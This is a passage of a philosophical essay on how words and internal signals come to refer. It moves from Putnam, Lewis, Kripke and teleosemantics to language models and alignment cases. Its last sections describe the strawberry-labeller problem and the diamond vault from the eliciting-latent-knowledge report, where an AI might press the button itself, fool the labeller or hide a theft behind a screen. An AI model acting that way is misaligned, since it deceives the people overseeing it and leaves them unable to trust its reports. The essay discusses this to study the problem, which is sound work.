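A causal theorist will answer that causation fixes reference. On this view, the shuffled interpretation of "Judge" is wrong because the judge caused people to use that name and the clerk did not. Putnam anticipated this answer and replied that a realist will find it no easier to explain why the word "causes" picks out one particular relation than to explain why "cat" picks out cats.

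To show how the reply works, we can add a fourth thing to the small world, a label that the judge caused to be on the file, and add the sentence "The label refers to whatever caused it" to the theory. On the usual interpretation, "caused" relates the judge to the label, and "refers" relates the label to the judge. If we shuffle the judge, the clerk and the keyboard as before and leave the label alone, "caused" stands for a relation from the clerk to the label, "refers" stands for one from the label to the clerk, and the new sentence is still true. The reply became known as "just more theory" because the causal theory has added one more sentence that the shuffle can reinterpret.

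Lewis's first answer is that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The causal constraint requires that the thing an interpretation assigns to the label caused the label, not that the interpretation makes a sentence about causes true. The clerk didn't cause the label, so the shuffled interpretation violates the constraint even if it makes the sentence true. Similarly, reinterpreting a notice that states a lift cable's breaking load doesn't change the load at which the cable breaks.

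Michael Resnick gave a more formal reason to separate the two, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) explains. Putnam's reply works only if every condition on an interpretation corresponds to some sentence of the theory $T$. One legitimate condition is that the interpretation makes all of $T$'s sentences true. But $T$ can't state this condition, because Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences.

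Putnam's reply persuaded people despite this clear distinction, and Lewis partly blames the rules of debate. A sceptic can ask how the words in any answer get their reference, and then ask the same about the next answer. The person answering can't win this exchange, even if the first answer was correct and its words referred for exactly the reason it gave.

Lewis also concludes that we don't decide how the reference of our words is settled. He finds it a more tempting mistake to suppose, as people often do, that a theory of reference is true because we decided to use words that way. If that were so, any constraint would consist of something we say or think, and so would belong to the theory after all.

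### Some referents are more natural than others

Lewis preferred to let names refer by descriptions, many of them in causal terms, rather than adopt a purely causal theory. Descriptions are just more theory, so he needed a different kind of constraint. Following G. H. Merrill, he proposed that some candidates for reference are themselves more eligible than others. Most collections of things are arbitrary, but the few more eligible ones have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature.

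Merrill treated a collection as either eligible or not, but Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree. The silver things are a more eligible class than the metal things, which are more eligible than the green things. The "grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, rank far lower. The properties that physicists call fundamental rank highest, and other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. (Description length works in a similar way, except that Lewis takes nature to supply the language in which to measure it.) The right interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and giving our words eligible referents. A theory can therefore be false, because the interpretations that would make it true may give its words very ineligible referents.

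The constraint works well against most shuffles. Suppose we exchange only the judge and the clerk. The two are equally natural objects, so the names alone give no reason to prefer either interpretation. But "presses" must now stand for pressing-with-the-judge-and-the-clerk-exchanged, and every other verb that applies to either of them must be reinterpreted in the same way, which makes the whole interpretation unnatural.

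Naturalness can't single out one interpretation, though, if the world is perfectly symmetrical. Suppose a distant planet duplicates ours exactly, down to the water and the judge, and let the shuffle swap everything here with its counterpart there. Whenever one thing presses another, their counterparts do the same, so "presses" stands for the same relation as before, and so do "caused" and every other natural expression. Only the names refer to different things. Both interpretations are equally natural and make the same sentences true. The only remaining difference is that one judge caused our label and the other didn't. That has to count as a fact about the two women, since our sentences about causes are true under both interpretations.

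Button's more general objection to the constraint is that nobody has explained what makes one property more natural than another, or how we could find out. Two different sets of properties might also each be enough to describe the world completely, and nothing guarantees that a single interpretation is best. Lewis accepts that some vagueness remains. Rabbits, brief stages of rabbits and undetached parts of rabbits seem about equally eligible, so naturalness doesn't solve the qua problem.

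### Who is begging the question?

Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, recalls that in 1983 he charged Putnam with begging the question, for much the same reason as Lewis did. Putnam accused the realists of the same thing, and Ernest Sosa later called the result an impasse. Devitt disagrees, because Putnam repeated the "just more theory" reply without addressing the claim that causation itself, not a sentence about it, fixes reference.

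Devitt nevertheless came to think that the causal answer was incomplete. Uses of "cat" stand in some causal relation to cats, but they stand in other causal relations to dogs. We can define "reference\*" by one of these other relations, so that "cat" refers\* to dogs. Reference and reference\* are different relations, but the causal answer doesn't explain why we should care about reference and not about reference\*.

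Devitt answers that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman who thinks "I love that cat" strokes Nana, the cat in front of her. We can explain why Nana's presence led her to think this, and why she then reached for Nana, if we take her thought to be about cats but not if we take it to be about dogs. Similarly, someone who correctly believes "if I do this, I will get milk" ends up with whatever "milk" refers to, but may well not end up with whatever it refers\* to. Devitt admits that this leaves the qua problem unsolved.

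Some of Putnam's defenders think the charge of begging the question misses the point of the argument. Button stresses that Putnam never believed our words lack definite referents. The argument is a *reductio*, which refutes a view by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. Devitt mentions a related reading by David Leech Anderson, on which the real challenge is to offer a substantive and plausible causal theory. Putnam doubted such theories partly because he thought that calling one factor "the cause" and the rest "background conditions" reflects our interests and not the world. Devitt grants this but still assumes that nature provides some basis for distinguishing a name's relation to Nana from its relation to the dog next door. He has no account of causation to support that assumption.

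On this reading, both the charge and the argument are less damaging. The argument no longer gives anyone a reason to doubt that "cat" refers to cats. It is a demand that realists explain how the word does so, and a realist can admit to having no complete explanation while still holding that it does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to think that Lewis and Resnick are right, though it is still open whether later defences of Putnam by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Button succeed. Susanszky (2026), in *Model-Theoretic Arguments in Philosophy*, argues that Putnam was attacking epistemic structural realism, the view that we can know only the structure of the external world, and that critics have mistaken his target. On this account, Putnam's argument works against that view, and the objections of Lewis and Devitt fail. This is plausible at least for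 the shuffle, since shuffling preserves structure exactly.

Van Fraassen asks whose language the argument is about. When we discuss our own language, we can reject any interpretation on which "cat" doesn't refer to cats. Doing so relies on our understanding of the word, but so does stating Putnam's argument. Anthropologists who had only recordings of an unknown language couldn't reject interpretations this way. For them the argument is sound and unsurprising, because no amount of such evidence would give them a unique translation.

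### Plus and quus

Kripke raised a smaller version of the problem in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, presents it through a man called Jones, who has done many sums but never one with a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that Jones has misunderstood his own past use of "+". Perhaps he always meant *quus*:

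$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If so, he should have answered 5. All his past sums fit both functions.

A learner that fits a function to a file has the same problem, but Kripke's sceptic goes further. He lets us know everything about Jones's past behaviour, dispositions and mental life, then asks which of these facts makes it true that Jones meant plus. A satisfactory answer must pick out addition and explain why 125 is what Jones *ought* to say.

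Jones's disposition to answer 125 doesn't uniquely fix what he means by "+". Some numbers are too long for him to read in his lifetime, so his dispositions equally fit a function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers he can handle and gives 5 for the rest. Appealing to what he would say under ideal conditions, with a larger brain and unlimited time, doesn't solve the problem, because those conditions don't guarantee that he gives the sum. If he meant subtraction by "+", he would answer 11 to 68 + 57, and if he meant multiplication, he would answer 3,876, however much time he had. To exclude these cases, we must add that he means addition, which is what we were trying to explain. Dispositions also include the tendency to make mistakes, so they don't by themselves determine which answers are mistakes.

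Another suggestion is that Jones meant plus because plus is simpler. Simplicity gives an observer good reason to guess plus, but the sceptic has already granted the observer all the evidence and is asking what would make that guess true. Simplicity answers this only if it helps make the guess true, not just likely. Lewis gives naturalness this role when he holds that "+" refers to addition partly because addition is the more natural function. Anyone who accepts eligible referents for "cat" can give the same reply to quus, though those who find eligibility mysterious for "cat" will find it mysterious here too.

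The causal answer doesn't apply directly to "+", since numbers don't cause anything. It should work better for names and kinds. Colin McGinn suggested that "tiger" can't include aardvarks, because only tigers stand at the start of the causal chain that leads to our present use of the word. Miller replies on the sceptic's behalf that we could define a *tigvark* as anything that is a tiger before some future date or an aardvark from that date on. Every animal at the start of the chain would then count as both a tiger and a tigvark. We could object that we wouldn't call an aardvark a tiger after that date, but then we would be appealing to dispositions again.

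In Penelope Maddy's account of naming, the word "gold" attaches to the metal and not to the colour because gold activates a certain structure in the namer's brain and yellow flowers don't. But fool's gold activates the structure too, and a speck of real gold across the room does not. Maddy answers that the world determines which things are of the same kind as the sample that was named. Miller accepts this but points out that the world doesn't determine which kind the word "gold" refers to.

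*The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) defends the causal answer against a related objection by Martin Kusch. To solve the qua problem, a person who names something must think of it as, say, an individual. Kusch's sceptic then asks whether by "individual" she means *quindividual*, something that can consist of one man until 2006 and another man afterwards. Douglas replies that speakers constrain one another by accepting some uses of "individual" and rejecting others, and that this pattern of acceptance depends on the word's causal history. Nobody would accept the deviant use, so the sceptic can no longer interpret the namer's thought that way.

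This helps with cases that speakers would recognise and reject, but it is less convincing for cases beyond anyone's reach. A community's past reactions are finite, just as Jones's sums are, and no community reacts to numbers too long for any of its members to read. Douglas claims only that a causal reply to Kripke need not fail because of the qua problem, and that seems right.

### Naming the cause and being connected to it

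Lewis advised causal theorists not to trade a real causal theory for a description in causal terms. His advice concerned human speakers, and extending it to a machine is an inference. An engineer can write "the actual cause of this file" into a system's objective and add that "cause" means real causation, but both additions are symbols that the system still has to connect to something.

Suppose two systems contain this same line of code, and each has a memory slot for the location of the file's author. In system A, cameras and court records update the slot, so when the judge moves from room 3 to room 5, the slot changes from 3 to 5. In system B, the slot copies a room number that someone once typed at the top of the file, so it doesn't track the judge, even though the line of code is the same.

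To be connected to the judge in the right way, the slot should meet three conditions. First, it should change when someone moves the judge, even if the text of the file stays the same, but not when someone moves the clerk. Second, the connection should extend to action, as it does for Devitt's woman and her cat. When the system sends a guard to the location in the slot, the guard should arrive at the judge's door. Third, the slot should recover from error. If someone enters a false room number in the court records, later sightings of the judge should correct the slot.

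None of these conditions depends on what the system's code calls the slot. An engineer could rename it "clerk", and the cameras would still follow the judge. Changing the symbols doesn't change the wiring, for the same reason that reinterpreting the word "caused" doesn't change who caused the label.

A learner that has only the file is in much the same position as van Fraassen's anthropologists with their recordings. The engineer is in a different position because she can use her own word "judge" to check whether the slot follows the judge, without first refuting Putnam.

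Kripke's problem is harder for the engineer to avoid. A slot that follows the judge until she retires, and her successor after that, passes every test the engineer can run before the retirement. Looking inside the system may show whether the slot will stay with the judge. It probably will if it depends on recognising her face, and it won't if it depends on who sits in a certain office. But a system that relies on faces might one day start to follow the judge's twin sister. Its wiring would explain why, but wouldn't determine whether this was a mistake. The engineer can call it one because she had the judge in mind when she built the system.

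## Which cause a signal stands for

If the cameras follow the judge's twin sister, that can count as a mistake because the engineer meant them to follow the judge. Nobody designed frogs, yet a frog that snaps at a pellet also seems to make a mistake. If it does, something other than a designer's intention must determine what the signal in its brain stands for. Perhaps the same kind of thing determines what a signal inside a trained machine stands for.

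A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. Light reflected from a passing fly forms a moving pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern sets off a signal in the brain that triggers the tongue. The distality problem is to explain why the signal stands for the fly, a distal cause, and not for the retinal pattern, a closer cause of the signal. The disjunction problem is to explain why the signal means "fly" and not "fly or pellet", given that a passing pellet also sets it off.

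The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the problems through a crude causal theory, on which a frog's signal stands for flies if and only if flies always cause it. Jerry Fodor pointed out that this makes error impossible. Once a pellet has set off the signal, the signal can mean at most "fly or pellet", which is true of the pellet. The pattern on the frog's retina also fits the theory better than the fly does, because it is present every time the signal occurs.

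Even if we can show that the signal stands for something out in the pond, we still have to determine which property it stands for, since a fly is also small, dark and nutritious. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls uncertainty about the stage of the causal chain "horizontal" and uncertainty about the property "vertical". The vertical kind resembles the qua problem for names.

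### Information and learning

Fred Dretske's account starts from information. He defines a signal as indicating a fly only if a fly is there and, under normal background conditions, the signal makes the probability of a fly 1. If one signal in twenty comes from a pellet, that probability is 0.95, so the signal only ever indicates "fly or pellet".

In 1981 Dretske tried to explain how a signal can be wrong by appealing to a learning period. While someone is learning to recognise flies, a teacher makes sure that only flies set off the signal. This fixes the signal's content, so if a pellet sets it off later, the signal is in error. Fodor objected that a pellet would have set off the signal during the lessons too, if one had been present, so even then the signal carried only the information "fly or pellet". The account also doesn't cover frogs, which aren't taught to recognise flies.

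Dretske proposed in 1986 that a signal represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so a signal can be wrong. But Dretske saw a difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. We could say that the bacteria's magnets misrepresent where the safe sediment is, or that they correctly represent the local magnetic field. The bacteria find the sediment by following the field, so selection favoured detecting both.

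The same goes for flies and retinal patterns. Even if a frog could also detect flies by their buzzing, its signal might still stand for "this pattern or that buzz". Dretske concluded that a creature must be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearby causes covers them all. This requirement would deny definite content to the frog's signal and to any innate perception. Dretske later seems to have dropped the general requirement.

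### Breaking one link at a time

According to Fodor's own answer, asymmetric dependence, a signal means "fly" if flies cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because flies do. If flies stopped setting it off, pellets would stop too, but if pellets stopped, flies would still set it off.

This seems to solve the disjunction problem. If we sharpen the frog's eyesight until it can tell pellets from flies, flies still set off the signal. But if we rewire the frog to ignore anything that looks like a fly, pellets no longer set it off either.

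But the result depends on how we break the link. If we leave the frog unchanged and make all flies pale, they no longer set off the signal but dark pellets still do, so the signal now seems to mean "small, dark, moving thing". The distality problem is harder still. Making flies pale leaves the link from retinal pattern to signal intact, but blocking that link also stops flies from setting off the signal, so the retinal pattern is the best candidate for what the signal means. Fodor replied that people can detect a thing in endlessly many ways, so their thoughts about it depend on no particular pattern, but this reply doesn't apply to a frog with only one way to detect flies.

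### What selection favoured

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed from 1984, ties what a signal stands for to biological function. On the usual view of functions, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is how our ancestors' hearts helped them to survive. A damaged heart still has this function, so we can say as a matter of fact that it has gone wrong. Learning can also establish functions, which helps to explain how we can think about things that played no part in our evolution. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of iPads.

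In Millikan's version, a producer sends a signal to a consumer. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue. The signal's content is whatever had to be present for the consumer to do its job in the way that helped ancestral frogs survive. That job was to feed the frog, so a signal about a particular place and time means that frog food is there at that time.

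Suppose the signal occurred 100 times in ancestral frogs, 80 times because of a fly and 20 times because of drifting debris that made the same retinal pattern. The presence of a fly explains why 80 of the snaps fed a frog and 20 didn't, whereas the pattern can't explain it because it was there all 100 times. As Artiga puts the rule, we hold the signal fixed and ask what else explains the consumer's success.

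Ancestral frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, but these are present even when the signal is absent, so Millikan's defenders can exclude them as background. A harder objection is that ancestral frogs did well only when the fly carried no infection and no crow was nearby, so the signal might seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that it could mean this only if the visual system's function were to produce signals that matched such a specific condition, and nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that much information.

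Karen Neander starts from the system that produces the signal. A visual system can only have the function of responding to things that affect it, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, so the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving". Neander solves the distality problem by distinguishing means from ends: selection favoured responding to the retinal pattern because that was a way of responding to the object, not the other way round. But responding to small, dark objects was also a way of getting food, so the same reasoning would make the signal mean "food" if Neander did not also require causal sensitivity. Critics, including Artiga, have questioned whether the parts of Neander's theory fit together.

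Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two theories disagree even more. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them see and enjoy red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at red things, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them means "no snorf this way", though they may never have seen a snorf and would willingly join a crowd of snorf carrying a red flag. On Neander's theory, it means "red". Millikan accepts the strange result, arguing that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could not represent food as nutritious, since it can't see nutrition.

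The contents Neander assigns are probably more useful for explaining how a frog sees, and Millikan's for explaining why snapping benefited frogs. Suppose engineers tuned the cameras over many trials in which a guard had to reach the judge. Neander's approach suggests that the cameras' signal stands for a face of a certain appearance, in which case signaling at the twin sister is not a mistake. On Millikan's approach it is a mistake, because the trials succeeded only when the guard reached the judge.

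### When the candidates never came apart

Now suppose that all 100 ancestral snaps caught a fly. The success rate is no longer a reason to choose the fly over the retinal pattern, since both were present every time. Millikan can still reply that flies feed frogs and light doesn't, but this relies on knowing how the snaps succeeded, not just when.

Even knowing the history of selection is not enough to decide what a signal stands for if both candidate causes contributed to the success. Fodor imagined a frog's pond in which all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Selection for snapping at flies was then also selection for snapping at small, dark, moving things. The fly had to be dark for the frog to see it, small for the tongue to catch it, and nutritious to feed the frog. Millikan and Neander choose different properties because they look at different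 parts of the frog, and we can't tell from the history alone which part to look at.

Pellets raise a different difficulty, because if there were none in the ancestral pond, every success with a fly was also a success with a fly-or-pellet. Artiga thinks that a theory of content need not solve this by itself, because the same reasoning would allow "fly or flying pig". This is the same problem as tigvarks, and whatever excludes tigvarks should exclude flying pigs. That seems fair, but it means that something other than selection must rule out "fly or pellet". An engineer has an advantage over evolution, because she can put pellets in the pond during training and reward the system only for flies.

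Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, broadens the kinds of history that can determine content. A system represents things if it produces some outcome in varied circumstances, if evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome, and if its internal parts achieve the outcome by using their relations to the environment. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, though one that also responds to light might. The framework suits highly connected brains because it doesn't require a clean division between producer and consumer. But content still depends on what explains success, much as it does for Millikan, so the worry about infected flies and crows may apply here too.

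Artiga adds a step to Millikan's method. We first list the properties that explain the consumer's success, such as being small, nutritious and a fly. The signal then stands for whichever property best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why the thing is small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain the other two. So the signal means "fly", and a toad that snaps at a pellet or a piece of cardboard is wrong. Millikan's emphasis on the consumer still rules out the retinal pattern as the signal's meaning.

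If the ancestors ate flies, aphids and leafhoppers, no single kind explains the rest, and the signal means "fly or aphid or leafhopper", or roughly "bug". Artiga finds this acceptable. The method works only if the world, rather than anyone's interests, determines which explanations are best, so people who doubt Lewis's natural properties will probably doubt this too.

For a frog whose ancestors ate only flies, the proposals differ over which snaps are mistakes.

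| Cause of the signal | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Small, dark, moving" (Neander) | "Fly" (Artiga) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A dark pellet | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| A small, dark, edible beetle | correct | correct | mistaken |
| An experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

The last row comes from real frogs. Those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch a hand or even their own legs.

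### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact replica of him. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But neither selection nor learning shaped the parts of his brain, so on standard teleosemantics they have no functions and his thoughts are about nothing. For the same reason, a frog assembled this way could not be wrong about a pellet.

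Neander replies that we are used to inferring functions from intricate organisation, because in nature the two always go together, and that this habit misleads us about Swampman. Neander and Millikan also compare the case with water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but this didn't show that it was possible. Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that if thoughts could exist without any selection, selection can't be what thoughts consist in.

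Other philosophers define function without referring to history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism survive and reproduce. On this view, the swamp frog's signal can stand for food from the start. Nanay's theory has also drawn heavy criticism.

It is harder to explain what a thought refers to without appealing to history when the thought is about a particular individual. Suppose Swampman "remembers" the judge. Nothing about his body connects him to her rather than to her counterpart on Twin Earth, and no amount of future usefulness would change that.

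### Optimised to reflect

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". This is appealing partly because it explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. The map and the territory carry equal information about each other, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the territory. A system that edits a file to match its predictions wrongly adjusts the territory to fit the map.

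Demski also argues against theories on which a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded man who believes he is in London when he is in Paris may have a detailed picture of his surroundings that is wrong throughout, but it is still about his surroundings, however well it fits somewhere else. This is the same point as in the Gödel and Schmidt case, but with optimisation, rather than a chain of speakers, fixing the reference. The proposal doesn't by itself solve the problems with the frog's signal, since evolution could be said to have optimised it to reflect flies, food or dark specks.

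A later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimiser actually shaped it, and structurally optimised if treating it as optimised predicts it well. Swampman's thoughts are at first optimised only in the structural sense. But so are gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2", so anyone who gives Swampman's thoughts meaning on this ground must also give meaning to the gas. Demski regards this as a choice and finds neither option disastrous. Even on the historical view, Swampman's brain would soon start to correct his thoughts as he looked around, which would give them meaning.

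One commenter tries to use the frog to distinguish Swampman from the gas. The frog's signal passes from its visual system to its tongue. Swampman has similar producers and consumers inside him, but the gas does not. The commenter concedes that without a history to identify the relevant consumer, several might qualify.

### Whether training gives language models such functions

A language model handles words as vectors, long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether these vectors can be about anything beyond language, apart from what human readers take them to mean. They require that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

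Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet, since people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said. Mandelkern and Linzen think the history of the words can be enough for them to refer, but Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a function. Models have not evolved, so they look for that function in training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Levinstein, likewise treats training as a form of artificial selection, though one that adjusts a model's weights to reduce error instead of mutating them at random.

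Their main argument concerns the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then strengthens internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. States that persist because they carry information about uranium acquire the function of carrying it, even though the model can still get uranium wrong.

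Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model means anything, when earlier training produces most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since quite simple organisms have meaningful states. The reply is sound, but the frog example suggests a different objection. If the judges never err, their approval always coincides with accuracy, as with the weather reporter that Friedl and colleagues describe.

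Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some domains. Their example is a network trained on Othello moves, similar to the networks Vafa and colleagues tested. When researchers changed its internal record of a piece from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses the record, but weaker evidence that the record has the function of tracking the whole board, since such networks seem to treat some different boards as the same.

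Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the Swampman result for machines. If a new model's random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained one, its states would be about nothing until it had some training of its own. If a model reached the same weights by text prediction alone, its states would have only the contents that text prediction can supply. So an engineer couldn't tell from two identical files of weights what each model's states meant. Adding a robot body wouldn't change what a model's states are about unless training then shaped those states by the results of the model's actions.

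Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside worries about exactly which content a state has, which they regard as misplaced in a scientific theory. That is reasonable for asking whether models' states are about the world at all. But designers who want a system to refer to one judge need to know which content its states have. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that models' contents may be partly or wholly "alien", following features of the world that mattered in training but match no human concept.

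Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the approach, arguing that only organisms, to whom the world matters, can ground anything. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) keeps functions but derives them from people's present purposes rather than from training. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, and each part's function is whatever it does that contributes to answering them. The engineers don't need to know how the parts work. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater, so certain minerals in it had the function of forming plates that resist cracking, though no Roman could have known about them.

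On this account, cameras that follow the judge's twin sister have malfunctioned, because the engineer uses them to protect the judge. But that purpose is a fact about the engineer, and the cameras will keep following the sister unless something inside the system responds to it.

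## Whether a label points to the object, the labeller or the button

An engineer could train the cameras to find the judge by marking each picture "right" when they have found her and "wrong" when they have found the judge's sister. The chain of causes behind each mark runs from the face, through the light and the engineer's eyes, to her opinion about who it is, and then to the key she presses. A system that learns from the marks could adopt any link in this chain as its goal. Philosophers raise the same problem about the frog, but a capable AI system can also act on the links, including the engineer and the key.

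### A strawberry on a pedestal

The standard example comes from Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. An AI has the task of putting a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and another, the labeller, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The causes of a press form a chain:

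$$\text{farm}\to\text{strawberry}\to\text{pedestal}\to\text{what she sees}\to\text{what she judges}\to\text{button}.$$

By the label, the designers mean the strawberry on the pedestal. But "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the labeller think of a strawberry" and "events that end with a press of the button" may sort the examples just as well.

When the labeller makes mistakes, later links in the chain predict the button presses better than earlier ones. Suppose she takes a plastic berry for a real one and presses the button. Whether the object is a strawberry doesn't predict that press, but whether she judges it to be one does. Suppose she then slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Her judgement doesn't predict that press, and a learner can predict it only by accounting for the peel.

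A general result in information theory, the data processing inequality, explains the pattern. If the strawberry $S$ affects the button $B$ only through the judgement $J$, then

$$H(B\mid J)\le H(B\mid S),$$

where $H(B\mid J)$ is the average uncertainty about the button, in bits, for someone who knows the judgement. The judgement already contains whatever effect the strawberry has on the button, together with the errors that came in on the way.

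The AI can't settle the matter by experiment. If it makes a realistic plastic strawberry to find out whether that counts, the labeller presses the button and the answer is "yes". If the AI presses the button itself, the answer is also "yes". A supervisor with an override button only adds another person for the AI to fool. The AI would do better to describe the plastic strawberry before making one, and ask whether the designers meant things that look like strawberries or only real strawberries.

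Yudkowsky also considers making the AI conservative, so that if every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, it buys the same brand there. Another idea is to forbid the learner to explain the labels by reference to the labeller. But its concept of "strawberry" might gradually acquire such complicated conditions on colour, shape and lighting that together they amount to a model of what fools the labeller. Designers might prevent this by limiting the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough.

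Tests during development may give no warning. An AI that knows nothing about human psychology can't learn the concept "what makes her think of a strawberry", so it may behave well until it understands people better.

### Counting the cost of mistakes

We can measure the advantage of the later links in bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and 10 of them are mistakes. As with the judge's file, a learner that minimises total description length pays for a concept plus its exceptions. If the concept gets a share $e$ of $N$ labels wrong, the exceptions take about

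$$N\,H(e)=N\big[-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\big]$$

bits. Say that the labeller misjudged eight objects and that her finger slipped twice.

| Concept | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Bits for 1,000 labels | Bits for 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strawberry on the pedestal" | 10 | 81 | 81,000 |
| "What the labeller judges" | 2 | 21 | 21,000 |
| "Whatever presses the button" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later concepts take longer to write down because they need a model of the labeller. A model that predicts all ten mistakes beats "strawberry" if it takes fewer than 81 extra bits to write down. That is only about ten characters of text, so with 1,000 labels "strawberry" probably wins, unless the learner already has a detailed model of people and can refer to this one briefly. With a million labels, the margin is about 81,000 bits, or several pages of text. A model of the labeller that needs 10,000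 extra bits overtakes "strawberry" after about 124,000 labels. More data of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse. Cleaning the data helps less than one might hope, because halving the error rate only reduces the million-label margin to about 45,000 bits.

This calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same as the data grow, that the learner chooses the shortest total description, and that it can predict the mistakes from something it observes. If the ten mistakes were random, a model of the labeller would save no bits, however many labels there were. If they all fell among 100 labels that she gave late in the evening, knowing the hour would cut the bits needed to record the mistakes from 81 to 47.

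But a learner could get that saving by keeping "strawberry" and adding a note that evening labels are unreliable. More generally, a good causal model of the room uses the strawberry, the judgement and the button together to predict the labels. The bit count shows which single link predicts the labels best, but neither that count nor better predictions determine which link a learner with the whole model will adopt as its goal.

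### The diamond in the vault

If the labeller never makes a mistake, the margin is zero, but the labels then give no reason to prefer "strawberry" either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu mostly concentrate on this case in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor, which takes recent video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video is rated best.

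Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it, the predictor must somehow represent the theft and the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents in this sense when people can't see it for themselves.

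The obvious approach is to attach a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Engineers train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it answers honestly in the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports its location. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answers throughout training. When the thief uses the screen, the translator's answer is "no" and the simulator's is "yes", which again leaves the AI free to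 choose plans that fool people.

The designers in the judge's case wanted to refer to the person who gave the answers, but the designers of the vault want to refer to the diamond. A person labelled the videos, so the human simulator is, as Christiano and colleagues write, "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". A learner told to find whatever produced these data would therefore be led to the labeller, and the better it followed the instruction, the worse the result would be. The designers need to refer to what the labels are about, which comes earlier in the chain that produced them.

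Better labels only partly solve the problem. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. The camera has 100 weak points, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. One that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right but still fails when the AI exploits a weakness that no human has thought of.

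AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but perhaps not as much as the predictor learns from training with the same amount of computation. The labellers could also try to adopt the predictor's way of modelling the world. But in the worst case, nothing in that model corresponds to "diamond", so they could no longer use it to label diamonds. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

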